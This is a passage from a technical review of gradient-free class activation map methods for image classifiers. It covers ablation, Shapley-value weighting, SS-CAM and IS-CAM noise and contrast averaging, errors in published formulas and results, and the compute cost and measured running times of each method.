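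Keeping only one channel fails in the opposite situation, when two channels matter only together. If the head is z = ReLU(a + b − 10) and both activations are 10, the logit is 10. Each channel gives a logit of 0 when kept alone, but removing it lowers the logit by 10. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes both situations in theory. In one, two neurons have identical outputs, so either can replace the other. In the other, two neurons determine the class jointly but carry no information about it separately.

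Redundancy also occurs in trained networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed pairs of units from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For one pair, the network still classified more than half of the digits in one class correctly when either unit was removed alone, but misclassified them when both were removed.

In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) studied three larger networks, including a VGG-16, trained on small photographs. They measured how closely each channel's activity followed the task, how strong its signal was and how much it overlapped with other channels in the layer. Signal strength and overlap predicted more reliably than task relevance which channels the network could do without, so a small loss when a channel is removed is poor evidence that the channel is irrelevant. However, they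 removed channels permanently and for all images, so their results don't establish how often redundancy distorts the map of a single image.

Li and colleagues address this by removing similar channels together. For each channel, they find the 5% of channels with the most similar activation maps, about 25 in a layer of 512. They record the score lost when the group is off and the score that remains when only the group is on. They average the two scores and combine the result with a Grad-CAM weight. In the example, the two face channels would form a group, and switching it off would reveal the missing 10 points.

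Grouping helped in their tests, but too little to show that redundancy is a serious problem for Ablation-CAM. They scored maps by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. When they combined removal scores with Grad-CAM weights, grouping raised the score from 0.4176 to 0.4376, and adding the switched-on score raised it to 0.4533. Ablation-CAM scored 0.4489 without grouping or gradients.

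*Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) applies both tests to the image. It keeps only the region that a channel outlines, as Score-CAM does, then hides only that region. One version of its weight adds the score of the first image to the score lost in the second. Hiding the face would remove the evidence for both face channels, so neither could compensate for the other. The method can still miss redundancy between places, since hiding one of two dogs in a picture may hardly change the score.

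### Averaging over all subsets

The last column of the example's table contains Shapley values, which come from game theory. They divide a group's joint result among its players. Imagine that all the channels start switched off and return one at a time in random order. A channel's Shapley value is the average change in score at the moment it returns:

φ_k = average over all orders of [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

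Here S is the set of channels turned back on before k, and v(S) is the score with only those channels on. Ablation-CAM measures the change in score when a channel is turned back on last, and keeping only one channel measures the change when it is turned back on first. In the example, whichever face channel is turned back on first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 5 over all orders. Shapley values add up to the difference between the full score and the score with every channel off, which is 12 here.

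Calculating exact Shapley values is impossible for a real layer, because 512 channels have 2^512 subsets. In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) estimate the values from random orders of the channels and call the method SHAP-CAM. Each order takes about one run of the head per channel, so 10,000 orders on VGG-16 need about 5 million runs for one image.

They used cosine similarity to compare this estimate with weights that take less computation, on 500 ImageNet images. A value of 1 means that two sets of weights are proportional. Ablation-CAM reached 0.972, Grad-CAM 0.489 and Score-CAM 0.195. Removing one channel at a time therefore gave weights nearly proportional to the Shapley values on this network, so the extreme redundancy in the example must have been uncommon among its important channels. Ablation-CAM's similarity was lower on two collections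 of everyday scenes, at 0.888 on PASCAL VOC and 0.908 on COCO.

#### LIFT-CAM

Jung and Oh's practical method, LIFT-CAM, replaces the sampling with one backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with a reference state, here with all channels set to zero. For each ReLU, DeepLIFT divides the total change in output by the total change in input, whereas an ordinary gradient uses the slope at the current input. It then shares out the result among the inputs.

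In the example with two face channels, the ReLU's input goes from 10 in the reference state to −10, and its output goes from 10 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, so each face channel, with an activation of 10, receives 5 points, and the grass receives 2. One backward pass recovers the Shapley values, although the ordinary gradient for both face channels is zero. The agreement is exact here because the two face channels are interchangeable. It is also exact for any linear head, but errors can build up when the head contains several nonlinear layers. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, LIFT-CAM's similarity to the sampled Shapley values was 0.980, slightly higher than Ablation-CAM's.

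Jung and Oh also compared Average Drop on 1,000 images from each collection:

| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31.89% | 30.73% | 30.74% |
| Score-CAM | 29.91% | 17.49% | 23.66% |
| Ablation-CAM | 29.41% | 25.49% | 23.99% |
| LIFT-CAM | 29.15% | 17.15% | 18.65% |
| SHAP-CAM, 1 order | 28.16% | 22.93% | 23.98% |
| SHAP-CAM, 100 orders | 27.48% | 16.71% | 18.27% |

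They conclude that maps improve as the weights approach the Shapley values. The SHAP-CAM results support this, since using more orders improved them on all three collections. But Average Drop evidently depends on more than how accurately the weights estimate the Shapley values. A single random order, which must give a crude estimate, beat LIFT-CAM on ImageNet, and Score-CAM did much better than Ablation-CAM on PASCAL VOC even though its weights were the least similar to the Shapley values.

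Shapley weights have two further problems. First, with a linear head, a channel's contribution is the same in every order, so its Shapley value is w_k F_k, the same drop that Ablation-CAM measures. Multiplying it by the activation map counts the strength of the response twice, as before. Dividing each activation map by its own sum first would correct this. Second, sampling puts the head in very unusual states, because a random order has, on average, half of the 512 channels missing, while Ablation-CAM removes only one.

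#### Shap-CAM and ShapleyCAM

*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assigns Shapley values to positions in the last convolutional layer rather than to channels. Each position is a player, so VGG-16 has 14 × 14 = 196 players. Removing a position replaces its values in all the channels with the average of the whole feature map. The score is the class probability, and each position's Shapley value is its value in the map, so there are no channel weights. Two channels that respond at the same position are removed together, so one can't keep the score up when the other is removed.

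Shap-CAM needs only forward passes, but Zheng and colleagues use 10,000 samples by default. If each sample is a full ordering of the positions, as their description implies, one map takes about 2 million runs of the head.

Zheng and colleagues report an Average Drop of 28.0% on ImageNet, against 31.5% for Score-CAM. Their figures for Score-CAM and the four older methods are identical to those Wang and colleagues published, although both papers describe a random selection of 2,000 images. Zheng and colleagues probably copied these figures, in which case the methods may have been tested on different images. In the energy-based pointing game on VGG-16, the difference was tiny, 40.45% against 40.10%.

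Cai's ShapleyCAM also treats positions as players but avoids sampling. It approximates the score using gradients and second derivatives, calculates the approximation's Shapley values with an exact formula, and averages them over each channel to get the channel's weight. This takes one more backward pass than Grad-CAM. It made almost no difference on ResNet-50, where ShapleyCAM's Average Drop was 13.85% and Grad-CAM's was 13.84%.

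| Method | Players | How it finds the values | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-CAM | Channels | Random orders | No |
| LIFT-CAM | Channels | DeepLIFT | Yes |
| Shap-CAM | Positions | Random orders | No |
| ShapleyCAM | Positions | Gradients and second derivatives | Yes |

*Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) lists LIFT-CAM and ShapleyCAM as gradient-free, although both depend on a backward pass. LIFT-CAM avoids the zero gradients of a saturated ReLU, but it requires access to the network's internal operations, whereas Ablation-CAM only requires changing the activation maps and running the head.

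## Averaging over noisy or scaled masks, and the choice of noise scale

Score-CAM scores each masked image only once, so an odd response from the network to that image gives the channel a misleading weight. Two methods from 2020 are meant to make the weights more reliable by averaging the scores of several altered versions of each masked image. SS-CAM (smoothed Score-CAM) adds random noise, and IS-CAM (integrated Score-CAM) varies the contrast. With N versions, both need N forward passes per channel instead of one.

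### An idea borrowed from gradient maps

*SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020) took the idea of adding noise from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which deals with a different kind of heatmap, one that shows the gradient of the class score at every pixel. These heatmaps are usually speckled, and *SmoothGrad* suggests that the speckle comes from gradients that fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. In its example, a change too small for a person to see greatly altered the gradient at a single pixel, although the network still classified the image correctly. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding noise to many copies of the image, computing a gradient map for each and averaging the maps.

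This reasoning does not apply directly to SS-CAM, which uses no gradients. In a ReLU network, the score changes continuously as the image changes, while the gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off, so scores should already be steadier than gradients. Wang, Naidu and colleagues do not measure how much the scores of masked images fluctuate. They motivate SS-CAM with a picture of a bull mastiff for which Score-CAM's map spreads well beyond the dog, a fault they attribute to the ReLU.

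SmoothGrad averages finished maps, which can remove speckle from them, while SS-CAM averages scores and uses each average to weight the original, noise-free activation map. The noise in SS-CAM can therefore change a channel's weight, but it can't smooth or sharpen the channel's activation map.

### Where the noise goes

The SS-CAM paper has two versions, which differ in where they add the noise. With X for the image, H_k for the mask and δ for fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the network scores these images:

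mask noise: X × (H_k + δ)

image noise: (X × H_k) + δ

The paper calls these SS-CAM(1) and SS-CAM(2). SS-CAM scores N noisy images for each channel, subtracts the baseline score from each image's score and averages the differences to get α_k. If σ is zero, both versions are the same as Score-CAM.

Mask noise changes each pixel's contrast. A mid-grey pixel has the value zero after preprocessing, so it stays grey whatever the noise is, while bright and dark pixels vary the most. If the noise makes the mask value negative, the pixel turns into its photographic negative. Image noise adds equally strong static everywhere, including in the regions the mask hides.

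The printed formulas add the N noisy images together before scoring, although the text describes scoring each one and averaging the scores. They also don't specify whether mask noise is added before or after the activation map is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If it is added before, noise with σ = 2 would swamp a channel that peaks at 0.1 and barely affect one that peaks at 50.

Fernandez's TorchCAM library offers only the mask-noise version. It adds the noise after rescaling, does not clip the result, and applies a softmax across channels to the averaged scores, a step the SS-CAM paper's formulas don't include. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines SS-CAM with the same formulas as TorchCAM's documentation. Both appear to contain the same mistake, multiplying the mask by the baseline image instead of the image being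 explained. With an all-zero baseline, every image would then be blank before scoring. TorchCAM's code uses the correct image.

### What σ and N do to a weight

Increasing the sample count N shrinks the random error in the average score in proportion to 1/√N, while the noise scale affects the value that the average approaches. That value is the mean score of the noisy images, which may differ from the score of the clean masked image. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, the two would be equal and the noise would add only random error, so any benefit of SS-CAM must come from the network's nonlinearity.

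A toy network with a single pixel x and the score ReLU(x) shows the effect. One channel's mask keeps the pixel, so x = 1, and another channel's mask hides it, so x = 0. Adding noise to x gives these average scores when N is very large:

| σ | Pixel kept | Pixel hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 1.1 |

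The hidden pixel gets a score because the ReLU keeps positive noise and discards negative noise. As σ grows, noise makes up most of both scores, so the two weights become nearly equal and the map looks much the same for every class.

This fits what Wang, Naidu and colleagues write about σ. They say that a low value leaves the maps too noisy, and that a high value should make them so similar across classes that they become useless. They describe their σ as carefully chosen, but they use σ = 2 throughout and publish no results for any other value.

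A large σ also makes each average less precise. With σ = 2, the toy network would score the hidden pixel above the kept one about one time in six for N = 10 and about one time in thirty for N = 35. The toy network exaggerates the problem because a real score depends on thousands of pixels, whose noise partly cancels out. Still, the SS-CAM paper used N = 35 for the maps that people judged and only N = 10 for Average Drop and the pointing game, so the two sets of results come from maps of different precision.

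### How large σ = 2 is

A mask runs from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 is twice the mask's range, and about four in five noisy values fall outside it. On average, a fully hidden pixel ends up with 1.6 times its original contrast and a fully kept pixel with 1.8 times. The two then differ mainly in how often the noise turns them into their negatives, which is half the time for hidden pixels and 31% of the time for kept ones. These figures assume that the noise is added after rescaling, as in TorchCAM.

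For image noise, the relevant range is that of the preprocessed pixels. The SS-CAM paper applies the standard ImageNet preprocessing to colours between 0 and 1, so the extremes are:

black, red channel: (0 − 0.485) / 0.229 = −2.1

white, blue channel: (1 − 0.406) / 0.225 = 2.6

Each colour channel spans about 4.4 units, so σ = 2 is about 45% of the range, or a standard deviation of about 115 on the scale from 0 to 255. In the hidden grey regions, about 27% of the colour values fall outside the range possible in a photograph.

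Large shapes remain detectable even under noise this strong. The noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, so averaging over a block of 16 × 16 pixels reduces its standard deviation from 2 to 0.125. But the network's filters for fine texture now respond mostly to the noise.

Smilkov and colleagues set the noise level as a fraction of the input's range, σ/(x_max − x_min), rather than fixing σ, and found that 10–20% gave the best balance between a clean map and a recognizable one. The SmoothGrad code in InterpretDL does the same, with a default of 10%. For preprocessed ImageNet pixels, 10–20% corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. For a mask, it corresponds to 0.1 to 0.2, which is at most a tenth of the value SS-CAM uses.

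SmoothGrad's range is only a rough guide. Smilkov and colleagues chose it by eye and found that the best noise level varied from image to image. It also applies to gradients, and scores may tolerate more noise or need less. But it shows that σ = 2 means little without the range of the values the noise is added to.

### Sweeps of the noise scale

The SS-CAM paper's warning about σ would be easy to test by drawing maps at several values and comparing them. The closest published tests do this for SmoothGrad:

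- *SAM* (2020), a study of how settings affect heatmaps, compared SmoothGrad maps at a σ of 0.2 with maps of the same images at 0.1 and 0.3. The maps changed greatly on ordinary networks. They were more stable on robust networks. For a robust GoogLeNet, the rank correlation between maps was 2.5 times as high as for the ordinary version.
- *Beyond Discriminative Regions* (2023) used SmoothGrad maps to outline objects. The overlap with the annotated outlines fell once the noise level passed 20%, and the maps could become unstable at 50%, which is close to the 45% of SS-CAM's image noise.
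- *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats pixel values outside the valid range as meaningless and argues that they add noise of their own to the finished map. Its test of this problem used a noise level of 20%, less than half of SS-CAM's.

The same literature gives a rough idea of how many samples are enough. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples, and *AdaptGrad* reports that the average settles at about 50 to 70. In *Beyond Discriminative Regions*, performance was fairly stable above 20. SS-CAM's N = 10 is below all of these, but SS-CAM may need fewer samples because it estimates only one number per channel, while SmoothGrad estimates a value for every pixel.

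Computing time probably helps explain why nobody seems to have run such a sweep for SS-CAM. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) left Score-CAM, SS-CAM and IS-CAM out of its quantitative tests because they took too long, and a sweep would repeat those tests at every setting. SS-CAM and IS-CAM have also attracted little attention, and Eshghi and colleagues include neither in their table of representative gradient-free methods.

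### IS-CAM and its recursion

*IS-CAM* (Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the random noise with a fixed series of contrasts. It is modelled on Integrated Gradients, which starts from a baseline image, raises the real image to full strength in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. Those gradients add up to the total change in the score, so the method can divide that change among the pixels. IS-CAM averages scores, which do not add up in this way, and their average only describes how the network responds to a region at different strengths.

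The description suggests a simple procedure. For N = 10, the network would score the masked image at 10% of its contrast, then at 20%, and so on up to 100%, and the average increase over the baseline would be the channel weight. The printed formula does something else:

M_(i+1) = M_i + (i/N) × (X × H_k), starting from M_0 = 0

Each step adds i/N of the masked image to everything accumulated so far. With N = 10, the ten images therefore have these multiples of the normal contrast:

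0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.1, 2.8, 3.6, 4.5

The series ends at 4.5 times the masked image instead of at the masked image itself. Half of the images in the series have more contrast than the original, and at the last step a white pixel has a value of about 10 to 12, although no pixel in a real image exceeds 2.6. Adding 1/N at each step, instead of i/N, would fix the formula.

The endpoint is (N − 1)/2, so it also depends on N. Naidu and colleagues report N = 15 for their main measurements, which would take the series to 7. A larger N extends the range of contrasts in the printed formula, whereas the procedure as described covers the same range in finer steps. The formula may be only a misprint, since the paper doesn't show the code behind its experiments.

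However, the error reached public software. The documentation of Fernandez's TorchCAM gives the same sum, which ends at 4.5 for the default N = 10. The code starts one step later and runs 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 5.5.

How much this matters depends on how the software turns scores into weights. As a rough approximation, suppose that a channel's increase over the grey baseline is proportional to the contrast of its masked image. This would hold exactly for the logits of a ReLU network without bias terms. Averaging then multiplies every channel's increase by the same number, the average contrast. If the increases serve directly as weights, the map is identical to Score-CAM's, however long the series is. A channel softmax instead makes the weights more uneven as the average contrast rises. The next table applies this to the earlier dog example, with values in the order face, body, grass,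 sky:

| Version, with a channel softmax | Average contrast | Channel weights | Finished map |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS-CAM as described | 0.55 | 0.55, 0.31, 0.10, 0.03 | 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0.16 |
| Score-CAM | 1 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.035, 0.005 | 1, 0.39, 0.12, 0.08 |
| IS-CAM's printed formula | 1.65 | 0.83, 0.16, 0.006, 0.000 | 1, 0.22, 0.05, 0.04 |
| IS-CAM in TorchCAM | 2.2 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.001, 0.000 | 1, 0.13, 0.03, 0.03 |

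IS-CAM as described would produce a broader map than Score-CAM, while the printed formula and TorchCAM's code produce narrower ones. Real networks have bias terms and respond unpredictably to extreme contrast, so the actual differences could be smaller or larger.

Naidu and colleagues write that changing N has no significant effect on how the map looks but a clear effect on the measurements. They cite their experiments, but their tables do not compare different values of N.

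The paper's title also calls the method "axiomatic-based". Naidu and colleagues quote two axioms from the work on Integrated Gradients, but they don't prove that IS-CAM satisfies them. IS-CAM violates the axiom that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same explanation. For example, if there is a ReLU between two layers, doubling the filter weights and bias of one channel and halving the next layer's weights for that channel doesn't change the network's outputs. The channel's mask and weight also stay the same, but its activation map doubles, so the channel counts twice as much in the finished map. Score-CAM and SS-CAM violate the axiom in the same way.

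### Results in the SS-CAM paper

Wang, Naidu and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. They also asked ten people with no background in deep learning to choose the best of six maps for each of 250 images. The results for VGG-16 were:

| Measure | Score-CAM | SS-CAM, mask noise | SS-CAM, image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 90.07% | 89.01% | 90.17% |
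| Average Increase (higher is better) | 0.60% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Energy-based pointing game (higher is better) | 40.10% | 40.27% | 39.70% |
| Share of people's choices (higher is better) | 14.92% | 14.60% | 20.60% |

The measured differences are tiny. In Average Increase, 0.05 percentage points is one image out of 2,000. SS-CAM preserved the network's confidence better than Score-CAM on 49.8% of images with mask noise and 47.8% with image noise. The paper gives no error bars, and Average Drop is near 90% for every method, which makes the methods hard to tell apart.

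Results on other networks are also inconsistent. In the pointing game, mask noise scored 0.79 points higher than Score-CAM on ResNet-18 but 2.49 points lower on SqueezeNet. Image noise scored slightly lower than Score-CAM on ResNet-18 and the same on SqueezeNet.

The clearest result is that people preferred image noise. It received 20.6% of the choices, and each of the six maps would have received about 15% if people had picked at random, so the lead is real in this sample. However, the images came from only five classes, and the maps used N = 35. The preference also doesn't match the measurements, since image noise did slightly worse than Score-CAM on both Average Drop and the pointing game.

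The paper also cites insertion and deletion scores in support of SS-CAM, but these come from a single picture of a coonhound. Mask noise improved the insertion score, raising it from Score-CAM's 59.41% to 70.02%, but worsened the deletion score, raising it from 28.29% to 43.96%.

### Results in the IS-CAM paper

Naidu and colleagues tested all three methods on 2,000 images, with σ = 2 and N = 15 for SS-CAM. They don't say whether they added the noise to the mask or the image.

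| Measure | Network | Score-CAM | SS-CAM | IS-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | VGG-16 | 48.22% | 45.92% | 48.13% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | VGG-16 | 9.92% | 11.46% | 9.92% |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | VGG-16 | 66.03% | 79.15% | 63.30% |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | ResNet | 64.23% | 64.53% | 64.85% |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | SqueezeNet | 13.42% | 12.06% | 13.00% |
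| Energy-based pointing game (higher is better) | VGG-16 | 43.07% | 42.46% | 43.17% |

On VGG-16, SS-CAM is worse than Score-CAM on every measure here, including Average Drop, although Naidu and colleagues write that SS-CAM does well on it. SS-CAM is slightly better on SqueezeNet, where it also has the highest Average Increase, 64.85% against 60.85% for Score-CAM. IS-CAM is almost the same as Score-CAM on insertion, deletion and the pointing game. Its largest advantage is 2.7 points in Average Drop on VGG-16, and it is 0.6 points worse on ResNet.

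Naidu and colleagues' Average Drop and Average Increase figures also add up to more than 100% in all their VGG-16 and ResNet results. This is impossible if the scores are probabilities, because Average Increase counts only images with no drop. For Score-CAM on VGG-16, for example, they report an Average Drop of 66.03% and an Average Increase of 51.85%, which add up to 118%. They may have used logits, which can become negative and so allow drops above 100%. Either way, the insertion and deletion scores are safer evidence from this paper.

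### An outside test

Englebert and colleagues included both methods in their comparison on 2,000 ImageNet images. They ran TorchCAM's versions with σ = 2 and N = 35 for SS-CAM and N = 10 for IS-CAM. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| IS-CAM | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| SS-CAM | 0.27 | 0.24 |
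| Grad-CAM++ | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.33 | 0.30 |

SS-CAM had the lowest score of all the class activation methods on both networks, well behind the method it was meant to improve. Englebert and colleagues used N = 35, the larger of the two values in the SS-CAM paper, so the size of σ is a more likely cause than a shortage of samples. However, they did not vary σ.

Smooth Grad-CAM++, which averages Grad-CAM++ maps over noisy copies of the image, also did worse than plain Grad-CAM++. In a separate study, Naidu and colleagues found that adding noise worsened insertion and deletion scores for both the gradient-based method and the gradient-free one.

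IS-CAM did about as well as Score-CAM, even though TorchCAM's code raises the contrast to 5.5 times its normal level. This is plausible if most channels' scores rise roughly in proportion to contrast, because the channels then keep their order and the strongest still dominate the map. Englebert and colleagues measured how far a map can change when the image changes very slightly. On ResNet-50, IS-CAM's maps were less stable, at 0.033 against 0.019 for Score-CAM, while on VGG-16 the two were close, at 0.043 and 0.047.

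These results are evidence against SS-CAM at σ = 2, but they don't cover smaller values. Lowering σ brings SS-CAM closer to Score-CAM, so it should recover most of the lost score. The extra forward passes are worthwhile only if some σ between 0 and 2 does better than Score-CAM.

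## How many forward passes a map takes

Every method in this family starts with one ordinary forward pass, which produces the activation maps. The number of further passes depends on C, the number of channels in the chosen layer. This number is already large, and SS-CAM and IS-CAM multiply it because they average over N samples.

Grad-CAM adds one partial backward pass. *FAME* (2026), which introduces a heatmap method for image classification and face recognition, attributes Grad-CAM's speed to this pass going back only as far as the activation maps. Score-CAM adds one forward pass per channel, plus one for the baseline image if the software doesn't use a channel softmax. Ablation-CAM reruns only the head, once per channel. SS-CAM and IS-CAM score N altered images per channel.

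| Method | Passes after the first | VGG-16 (C = 512) | ResNet-50 (C = 2,048) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 partial backward | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | C, through the head only | 512 | 2,048 |
| Score-CAM | C | 512 | 2,048 |
| SS-CAM or IS-CAM, N = 10 | C × N | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| SS-CAM, N = 35 | C × N | 17,920 | 71,680 |

*CF-CAM* (2025) presents IS-CAM as a way to keep Score-CAM's cost at a practical level. In fact IS-CAM costs N times as much.

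These counts are for the last convolutional layer. Earlier layers usually have fewer channels, so Score-CAM needs fewer passes. But they also leave more of the network in the head, so each Ablation-CAM pass takes more compute.

The number of target classes hardly affects how much computation the gradient-free methods need. Score-CAM uses the same masks for every class, and each pass returns the scores of all the classes, so the 512 passes that provide the weights for "dog" also provide the weights for "cat". Grad-CAM needs another partial backward pass for each class, but that pass takes so little computation that Grad-CAM still needs less in total, even for maps of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

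### From passes to arithmetic

A pass through VGG-16 is a different amount of work from a pass through ResNet-50, so pass counts alone can't compare the two networks. A better unit is the multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition, which makes up nearly all the work in a convolutional network. For a convolutional layer, the number is:

output cells × output channels × input channels × cells in the filter

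The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 × 14 output cells, 512 channels in and out, and 3 × 3 filters, which comes to about 462 million multiply-adds. Adding up all the layers gives about 15.5 billion for one pass through VGG-16 and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, with images of 224 × 224 pixels. The cost of one map is then:

| Method | VGG-16, billions of multiply-adds | ResNet-50, billions of multiply-adds |
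|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 16 | 4 |
| Ablation-CAM, head only | 79 | 8 |
| Score-CAM | 7,900 | 8,400 |
| SS-CAM or IS-CAM, N = 10 | 79,000 | 84,000 |
| SS-CAM, N = 35 | 277,000 | 293,000 |

Score-CAM needs nearly the same amount of computation on both networks. ResNet-50 has four times as many channels in its last convolutional layer, so it needs four times as many forward passes, but each pass takes about a quarter of the computation.

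Ablation-CAM takes far less computation than its pass count suggests, because it only has to rerun the network's head for each removed channel. In VGG-16, the head's three large fully connected layers account for only 0.8% of the multiply-adds in a full pass, so 512 runs of the head equal about four runs of the network. A map therefore takes about five times as much arithmetic as a Grad-CAM map. On ResNet-50 it takes about twice as much, and the shortcut for linear heads removes the extra arithmetic. If the software reruns the whole network for every removed channel, Ablation-CAM takes as much computation as Score-CAM.

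Larger images don't increase the number of passes for any of these methods, but each pass takes more computation. Doubling the height and width roughly quadruples the computation in the convolutional layers. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, also needs more passes on a larger image. According to *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), the number grows with the square of the image's side if the patches stay the same size.

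### What batching changes

A graphics processor (GPU) can run many images through a network at once, as a batch. Score-CAM suits this well because no masked image depends on the result for another. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode collects all the masked images into a batch before scoring them. With batches of 32, the 512 masked images for VGG-16 take 16 runs instead of 512.

Running a batch of 32 images takes longer than running one image, but usually much less than 32 times as long, because one small image leaves most of the processor idle. Once batches are large enough to keep the processor busy, making them larger saves almost no time. Batching doesn't change the total number of multiply-adds.

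Larger batches need more memory. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 outputs 64 grids of 224 × 224 values per image, or about 13 MB at four bytes per value. The second layer takes these as input and produces an output of the same size, so the processor must hold about 26 MB per image. That is 0.8 GB for a batch of 32 and 13 GB for all 512 masked images at once. For SS-CAM on ResNet-50 with N = 35, the noisy images alone would fill 43 GB, so the software has to process them in smaller batches.

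Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, compared the time and memory used by occlusion and the original CAM on a network that detects prostate cancer in tissue slides. The network was a VGG-16 with a simplified head, run on an Nvidia A40 with 48 GB of memory. For one slide, cut into 1,499 tiles, occlusion took 26.9 minutes and 36.3 GB, and the original CAM took one minute and 1.1 GB. Occlusion probably needed so much memory because it processed large batches of partly covered tiles, though the paper doesn't give a reason. Score-CAM would need about 767,000 masked images for the same slide.

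### Measured times

*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct recent comparison. On an Nvidia 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, Grad-CAM took 0.028 seconds per ImageNet image and Score-CAM took 4.036 seconds, about 144 times as long. On the paper's five other image collections, Score-CAM took between 121 and 155 times as long. The paper doesn't state the batch size.

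| Test | Graphics card | Grad-CAM, seconds per image | Score-CAM, seconds per image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekdegue and colleagues | 1080 Ti | 0.028 | 4.036 | 144 |
| Cai | A40 | 0.036 | over 2.3 | over 64 |
| Feng and colleagues | RTX 3070 | 0.078 | 4.647 | 60 |

Cai's figures are averages for ResNet-50 over the whole ImageNet validation set, which took Grad-CAM 30 minutes to process and Score-CAM more than 32 hours. Grad-CAM was slower in this test than on the older 1080 Ti, so the 30 minutes may include overheads such as loading the images.

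All three ratios are far below what the amount of computation would suggest. On ResNet-50, Score-CAM does about 2,000 times as much work as Grad-CAM. If the times from Dekdegue and colleagues are for the last layer of ResNet-50, the network used for their main results, Score-CAM took only about 2 milliseconds per masked image, while Grad-CAM took 28 milliseconds per map. The masked images almost certainly went through in batches, while Grad-CAM processed one photograph at a time and left the GPU mostly idle.

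Grad-CAM could also use batches, by processing many different photographs together. At 2 milliseconds per photograph, the network would process the 50,000 validation images in under two minutes, and loading them would probably take longer than computing their maps. For a large collection, the gap between the methods may therefore be much wider than 144 to 1. *FAME* avoids comparing batched runs with sequential ones by running every method sequentially in its face-recognition test, because the existing implementations of the other methods were not parallelized.

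The third row of the table comes from *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which also reports a time of 2.206 seconds for Ablation-CAM. It lists 256 forward passes for both gradient-free methods, which matches the number of channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, one of the paper's two networks. Ablation-CAM took about half as long as Score-CAM. Running only the head would have cut the arithmetic by much more than half, so either the software ran the whole network each time or fixed overheads took up most of the time.

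Because timings depend so much on hardware and software, Eshghi and colleagues ask papers to report how many forward and backward passes each method used. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* compares other kinds of explanation methods on very large images, giving each roughly the same number of forward passes. The same test would be useful for class activation maps, as long as it didn't count running only the head as a full pass.

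### When the wait matters

At the speeds Dekdegue and colleagues measured, maps for all 50,000 validation images would take about 23 minutes with Grad-CAM and 56 hours with Score-CAM. SS-CAM with N = 35 would take about 82 days if each pass took as long as in Score-CAM. Because gradient-free methods take so long to run, Cai left them out of a comparison on the full validation set, which is the largest test of class activation maps.

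Smaller tests also become slow when researchers repeat them. On one such card, Score-CAM would take a little over two hours for 2,000 images, the usual sample, and SS-CAM with N = 35 would take more than three days. Comparing five noise scales for SS-CAM would take over two weeks.

Testing a map with deletion and insertion curves in steps of 1% adds about 200 passes, whichever method produced the map. This narrows the relative gap between methods. On ResNet-50, producing and testing a map takes about 200 passes with Grad-CAM and 2,250 with Score-CAM, a ratio of 11 to 1.

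In live use, the wait for each image matters more than the total time. At 0.028 seconds per map, Grad-CAM could produce about 35 maps per second, enough for ordinary video, whereas a Score-CAM map would arrive four seconds late. Krebs and colleagues wanted pathologists to use the maps while examining slides, and they warn that slow methods can discourage people who work under pressure.

For someone investigating a few images, running time hardly matters. Mapping ten suspicious misclassifications would take about 40 seconds with Score-CAM and 24 minutes with SS-CAM at N = 35. For larger jobs, Eshghi and colleagues suggest using gradients where they are reliable and switching to altered inputs only where the results are uncertain or inconsistent.

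Wang, Naidu and colleagues acknowledge that SS-CAM is much slower than Grad-CAM. They argue that such methods are meant for settings where a single error can do great harm, so the quality of the result matters more than the time it takes. Waiting a few minutes to catch a wrong diagnosis is reasonable, but only if the slower map is better, and SS-CAM did worse than plain Score-CAM in the independent test by Englebert and colleagues.

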